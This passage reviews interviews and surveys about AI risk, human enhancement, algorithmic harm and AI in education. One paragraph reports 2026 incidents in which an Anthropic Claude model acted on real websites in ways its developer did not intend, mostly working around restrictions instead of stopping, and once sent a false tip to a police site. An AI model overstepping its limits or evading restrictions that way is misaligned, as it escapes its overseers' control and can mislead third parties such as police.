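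Alexander analyzed the results in detail on Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. One question asked about Russell's argument that an advanced AI may pursue its goal at the expense of anything the goal leaves out. A reader of Sumner's post had given an extreme example, in which an AI told to make the electric grid efficient concludes that the grid would be perfectly efficient if nobody were alive to use it. Of the researchers, 11% said Russell's argument did not point to a real problem and 19% said the problem was unimportant. The other 70% considered it at least moderately important, though only 5% put it among the most important problems in the field.

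Yet 63% thought that working on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Because most respondents also accepted the argument for danger, many of them must have thought that the danger could wait. That combination is hard to show in an article that sorts people by how worried they are.

Sumner was right that the experts were divided. Some argue that AI will set off an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever better machines. Of the respondents, 29% called this argument likely to be correct, 50% called it unlikely and 21% gave it about an even chance. Their forecasts also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2062. When they asked about every *occupation*, it was a 50% chance by 2139. An occupation is made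 up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction and a 20% chance to an extremely good one.

About four in five of those contacted did not reply, and people with strong views on the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. But the respondents came from a defined group, unlike Illing's, and all worked in the field.

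*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later and much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The survey's forecast gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same team's survey the year before. Most respondents, 68%, thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A seriously worried AI researcher would have been unusual in the Popular Science article but was ordinary by 2023.

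### The answers in late 2026

The argument that there was plenty of time has aged worst. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to need nearly 50 years to do original high-level mathematics, as Slate Star Codex reported, but it took ten. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology. Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars no longer fits, because that problem is still remote while AI has advanced quickly. Fast progress doesn't show that the result will be dangerous, however.

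Incidents reported in 2026 also cast doubt on Caplan's claim that AI serves its creators. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had done things on real websites that the company had not intended, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

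The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. Still, the incident is a counterexample to a 2017 Econlib comment that AI could do no harm unless people connected it to a car, a robot or some other device, with guard rails around it. This AI needed only an internet connection and a web form. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incident doesn't test Sumner's own fear, which was about a person who *wants* an AI to do harm.

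The people Gordon wanted to hear from have now given their views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these employees think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

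## Technology and human nature, from 2017 to the podcast years

Illing also asked what people might do to themselves with biotechnology. He twice interviewed Michael Bess, a historian of science at Vanderbilt University. *Genetically engineered humans will arrive sooner than you think* (15 December 2016) dealt with Bess's book *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, and *Technology isn't just changing society* (23 February 2018) covered technology more broadly. The undated excerpt in Afflictor's *What's Happening Is Bigger Than Any One Of Us* almost certainly comes from the first interview. It shares no passage with the second, and the blogger mentions Bess's fear of a new kind of inequality, which Bess explained in the first.

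### Bess on human enhancement

Bess expected biotechnology to transform human life by the middle of this century. He told Illing that people might reach 100 and feel 45, and that drugs or electronic devices might improve memory and reasoning. In 30 or 40 years, people might control machines by thought, using a device worn outside the skull. Doctors might also build resistance to some cancers into a child's DNA at conception.

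Bess was more excited about epigenetics, the study of chemical changes that turn genes up or down without altering the DNA sequence. Parents who order a "designer baby" choose for someone who can't consent. With epigenetic tools, Bess said, a 21-year-old could read up on the options and change her own body or even her character. The claim about character is his most speculative, because personality depends on upbringing and on thousands of genetic variants, each with a very small effect.

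Most of Bess's dates are still decades away. Some paralysed people can already move a cursor by thought, but the best systems require surgically implanted electrodes. The blogger at Afflictor thought Bess was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. In an article adapted from his book, Bess had wondered how lifespans of 160 years would affect marriage, and the blogger replied that this was unlikely to concern anyone this century. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest confirmed lifespan.

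Illing's main concern in the first interview was fairness. He said he was always amazed at how little technologists think about the moral and political side of their work, and that presumably only rich people would have access to enhancement at first. Bess agreed that this would be "a very big problem". The rich already have better schools, housing and health care, and enhancement would make their advantage biological, so that someone born poor could hardly catch up. To prevent this, he said, the United States would have to "become Sweden" and offer the technologies to every citizen. He admitted that doing this worldwide would be far harder.

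### Can anyone steer technology?

Illing asked Bess to confirm that the revolution was coming "whether we want it to or not". Bess said it was, but he disliked the phrase because it suggested technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. He attributed this view to writers like Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that humans will merge with machines. Bess said most historians of technology think that technology and society shape each other. In his view, people may not be able to stop the revolution, but they can direct it towards their values.

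The river is an unfortunate image for someone who rejects determinism, since it implies that the water will come. Bess could have made a stronger case from history. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound for 27 years and then stopped, and Germany shut down nuclear power stations that still worked.

Afflictor objected that Bess's answer would work only "in a perfectly flat world". The blogger argued that because states and companies compete, some will push the limits to gain an edge, others will copy them, and no consensus will hold. The blogger also thought biotechnology would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons because the equipment and materials would be neither rare nor expensive.

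This is a good objection, but it is hard to reconcile with Bess's fear of inequality, which the blogger reported without disputing. If the tools are cheap enough for anyone to misuse, poor people may be able to afford them too. Both fears could come true in turn, if at first only the rich can buy enhancement and later nobody can control it.

A case from November 2018 partly supports each side. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, though most researchers in his field thought it far too early to try. One ambitious person had ignored the consensus, as Afflictor expected. But scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no rush of imitators followed.

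Bess sounded less hopeful by the second interview. He told Illing that genetic engineering might produce people tailored to particular purposes, "either by themselves over time or by other human beings", making them something like products. In 2016 he had offered adults redesigning themselves as an answer to the moral problem of designer babies, but now he saw them as part of the problem. He didn't explain the change, but competition could account for it, since a worker who has to enhance her memory to keep her job isn't choosing very freely.

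### Too little time to adapt

Bess said that smartphones and the internet were comparable in their impact to earlier revolutions in communication and transport, and that only bioengineering went far beyond them. But the internet had spread faster than earlier technologies. The web went from nothing to everywhere in 20 or 25 years, while the telephone took many decades. He worried that people no longer had time to see what a technology was doing to them and adjust.

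Illing said his biggest worry was that technology was developing "so much faster than our culture and our institutions", and that the gap could grow only so far before society became "dangerously unstable". He had put nearly the same idea to Cowen as a question in 2016, but this time he stated it as his own view.

Bess replied that people needed to ask specific questions about what they were gaining and losing, though many effects were impossible to foresee. When Illing asked whether society was equipped to do that, Bess said "insufficiently". Neither suggested how to measure the gap or recognise when it had become dangerous, so the claim is hard to test.

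Comparing the web with the telephone also makes the web's spread look more unusual than it was. Television went from fewer than one in ten American households in 1950 to almost nine in ten by 1960. In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn had already described the worry that institutions lag behind technology, which he called "cultural lag". Society has survived a century of this lag, perhaps because institutions eventually catch up, or perhaps because the dangerous technologies have only recently arrived.

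Illing raised a version of this objection twice. He opened the second interview by saying that people had panicked about new technologies since the printing press, and near the end he said he would "push back a little" because many readers would think Bess was overreacting. Bess answered that he only wanted to avoid change so deep and fast that it broke the bonds holding society together, and wasn't asking people in the year 2500 to be the same as people now. He then advised readers to think about which parts of the past five years had been most rewarding and what a flourishing life would be. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help much against competition between states and companies.

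### James Scott and the price of progress

In the autumn of 2017, between the two Bess interviews, Illing talked to James Scott, a Yale anthropologist, about the move from foraging to farming. In *Against the Grain*, Scott argues that this change was terrible for most of the people who lived through it. He told Illing that the alternative to foraging was an early farming state, not "the Danish welfare state". In those early states, people and animals crowded together and the first epidemic diseases developed. People have been as healthy and long-lived as they are today for only about 200 years.

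Scott's history counts against answering every worry about technology by pointing out that people have worried before. A forager who warned against farming would have been right for thousands of years, even though his distant descendants ended up better off.

Illing was more interested in how modern life makes people worse off now. He suggested that many are less happy, less free and more cut off from nature, and asked whether this was "the real price of civilization". Scott said that specialised, repetitive work had narrowed people's attention and made them more like machines. Illing then pressed him on happiness, and said he thought a culture of buying and comparing had reduced it. Illing was claiming more than he could know, because nobody can survey ancient foragers, and people in rich countries generally report being more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones.

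Scott passed over the point about happiness and talked about inequality, which he traced to farmland that families could own and pass on to their children. Bess feared that genetic advantages would work the same way.

### Algorithms already in use

Bess also told Illing that he was worried about AI that could do any kind of task and modify itself, because nobody could predict what it would do. He thought specialised AI, such as the software that drives a car or helps a doctor make a diagnosis, was "mostly harmless". He was then writing a book about technologies that could cause a catastrophe. *Planet in Peril* (2022) groups AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and proposes strengthening the United Nations step by step over the coming century so that governments can manage such dangers together. This answers Afflictor much better than the river did, though a reform that takes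 a century may come too late for someone who thinks technology already leaves too little time.

Within two months of each other, two other guests told Illing that ordinary software was already doing harm. One was Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany who wrote *Automating Inequality*. Vox published her interview as *How big data is helping states kick poor people off welfare* (2018), less than three weeks before the second interview with Bess. Privacy International's *Data exploitation used to restrict access to welfare* credits the Eubanks interview to Illing.

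The interview opens with an example from Maine, where people on welfare receive benefits on a card that works like a debit card. In 2014 Governor Paul LePage published a list of more than 3,000 transactions that cardholders had made in strip clubs, liquor stores and bars, and used it to argue for limiting benefits. None of this required intelligent machines. The cards made it easy to track where poor people spent money because they recorded where someone paid or withdrew cash, though not what the money was for, and LePage decided to search the records and publish the result.

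Illing interviewed the other guest, Safiya Umoja Noble, about search engines that April. She told him that when she began her research, searches for "black girls", "Asian girls" and "Latina girls" brought up mainly pornography on the first page of results. She said most people treat Google like a public library, although it is an advertising business in which information goes to the highest bidder.

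That explanation confuses advertisements, which Google auctions, with ordinary search results, where it doesn't sell places. Pornographers could still reach the top by designing their pages to rank well, which takes money and skill, so Noble may be right that the system favours people with resources. Illing asked whether the cause was purely commercial, and she said it was mainly profit. She didn't imagine racists sitting around a table at Google. She thought the engineers designing technologies for society "know nothing about society."

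Noble's most serious example was Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Roof wrote that he had searched Google for "black on white crime", and Noble said the results led him to white supremacist sites that were designed to look credible. The story relies on Roof's own account, and a person who types that phrase may already be partly persuaded. Still, a page of crime statistics at the top of the results would have given him a reason to doubt what he read next.

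Illing suggested that autosuggestion, which completes a search using what other people have typed, would always favour the majority's perspective. Noble agreed that people in a minority could never benefit from such a system. But Illing had just mentioned another case from Noble's book, in which racist websites had manipulated the search results for Martin Luther King Jr. Since white supremacists are also a small minority, a few people who work hard to influence a search engine can evidently outweigh a majority who never think about it.

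Noble also said that Google had suppressed much of the pornography, partly because she and others had complained publicly for six or seven years. Her example supports Bess's view of technology better than anything he told Illing, because people outside the company helped change how a widely used product worked.

### AI on the podcast

After Illing became a podcast host, his conversations about technology turned mostly to AI, and many were about what people believe about it and why. In one, he talked with the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who wrote *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, about the metaphors people use for minds and machines. Someone used to calling the brain a computer may find it natural to think a computer has a mind. They also discussed what people want when they turn to a chatbot for company, and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through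 technology. O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college before losing her faith, and she sees Christian hopes of resurrection in Kurzweil's predictions, which Bess had called deterministic.

In 2025 Illing interviewed his Vox colleague Julia Longoria, who had spent a year on *Good Robot*, a four-part podcast series about the ideologies of the people who build and fund AI. She wanted to understand why many of the technologists who promise that AI will solve the world's problems also warn that it could destroy humanity. In Illing's *The people who want AI to replace us*, the writer Sigal Samuel discussed how some people in the AI world see AI as humanity's rightful successor and would welcome the replacement. Samuel traced their vision to old religious ideas about salvation.

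Conversations like these can explain why a company takes risks that outsiders find bizarre, but not whether the risks are real. A person who fears AI for quasi-religious reasons may still be right that it is dangerous, just as an engineer with a large salary may be right that it is safe.

Illing devoted a 2024 episode, *A brief history of extinction panics*, to the objection that people have always panicked. His guest, Tyler Austin Harper, had compared the fear of AI with the fears of the 1920s in a New York Times essay. They discussed the most outlandish predictions and some problems that Harper considered more plausible. History can show that people are prone to this kind of fear, but it is a biased guide to whether they are right. People can only look back on false predictions of human extinction, because nobody would survive a correct one.

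In The Gray Area's *Is ChatGPT killing higher education?* (2025), Illing talked with James Walsh, a features writer at New York magazine, about students who use AI to do their coursework. Vox published the conversation as an edited Q&A, like his earlier interviews. Illing again raised what he called "the obligatory question," whether he and Walsh were just old people yelling at clouds, and said that even Socrates had panicked about the written word.

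Walsh said the worry about cheating wasn't a generational panic, since adults use the same tools, but allowed that it "might be a moral panic" now and not in a year. He also noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called ChatGPT a calculator for words but had also said that AI could mean "lights out" for humanity. Altman's statements are inconsistent, but extinction is a different danger from cheating. Walsh could have given a better reply using Illing's own example, Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates argues that writing will weaken people's memories. It probably did, since few people now can recite a long poem by heart. Writing was worth that loss, but a student who never drafts an essay may lose something too.

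Walsh's evidence came from months of talking to students and professors. Some professors hide odd words such as "broccoli" in an assignment, so a student who pastes it into a chatbot without reading it gets an essay that mentions broccoli. A student who rewrites about a third of the text is much harder to catch. AI-detection software checks only the wording, so it misses students who get their ideas from a chatbot and write the sentences themselves. Most of the professors Walsh met were close to despair. One at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had made her whole textbook with AI, told him it was the best class she had ever had, but he considered her an outlier.

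Illing argued more in this interview than he had with Bess. He drew on his years of teaching and on friends still at universities, who felt that administrators had left them to deal with AI alone. He said administrators had changed everything within weeks when the pandemic threatened their income. He called AI potentially an "extinction-level threat to the very idea of higher education", yet said administrators seemed comfortable as long as students kept paying tuition. He asked Walsh if that was too harsh, and Walsh said it wasn't, but no administrator was there to disagree. The comparison with the pandemic is also a little unfair, because closing a campus is a simple decision, and nobody yet knows what should replace the essay.

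In his introduction, Illing described Walsh's article as a story about technology that "moves faster than our institutions can adapt". He had told Bess almost exactly the same thing seven years earlier, but he was then talking about gene editing and the middle of the century, while he could ask Walsh how students were cheating at the time of the interview.

Illing was still asking about readiness in 2026. According to Vox Media's episode notes, he and the journalist Kelsey Piper spoke on 27 March about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. They thought the public debate was stuck between panic and indifference. The real fear, according to the notes, was of "powerful systems sliding into everything before we're ready".

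On 20 April Illing interviewed Katrina Manson of Bloomberg about Project Maven. The US Defense Department started the programme to analyse drone footage, and its AI tools now help identify targets and speed up decisions in battle. Illing and Manson discussed what it means to keep a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person has to approve the system's recommendations. That approval is a weak safeguard if the person has only seconds to give it and no independent way to check the target.
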